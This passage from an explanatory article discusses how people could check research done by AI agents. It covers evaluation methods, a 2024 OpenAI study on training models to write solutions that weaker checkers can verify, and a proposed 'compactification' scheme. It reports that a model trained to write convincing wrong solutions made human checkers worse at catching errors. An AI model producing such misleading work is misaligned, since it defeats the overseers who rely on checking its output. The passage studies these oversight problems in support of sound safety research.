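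Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that other industries need to solve the same problem. A company that wants AI to find cancer drugs or choose a business strategy also has to judge work without a quick, clear score, so a lot of money should go into better evaluation methods. But he recognises that those methods might come too late. Developers could automate AI research first, because so much of it has clear scores, and reach very capable models before anyone has learned to evaluate fuzzier work.

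### Research that is easier to check

Developers could also train agents to explain themselves more clearly. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school mathematics, rewarding a model for correct solutions that a weaker model could verify. As training went on, people working under time pressure became better at checking the solutions. The team also trained the model to write wrong solutions that looked right, and people became worse at catching those. The training therefore helps checkers only if it rewards correct answers alone. Developers can easily ensure this in school mathematics, but they can't on tasks that are hard to supervise.

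People could also handle the volume of research by reading less of it. An agent could pick out the most important papers for them to check, but they would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest "compactification", in which an agent periodically produces a few new pieces of research that capture the findings of a large collection. A second agent reads only those pieces and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers, with better predictions earning a higher score. People would then have much less to check and fewer hidden links between papers to worry about.

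Nobody appears to have tested this yet. The score rewards a faithful summary of the collection, including its wrong conclusions, so if the original papers share a false assumption, a perfect condensation will contain it too. The condensation might still help by stating the assumption once, where a reader can question it, instead of leaving it implicit in hundreds of papers. But GIANT's summary estimates also condensed a huge amount of work, and they hid the bias. Anyone who relies on condensed research will also need access to the original experiments and enough time to examine some of them.
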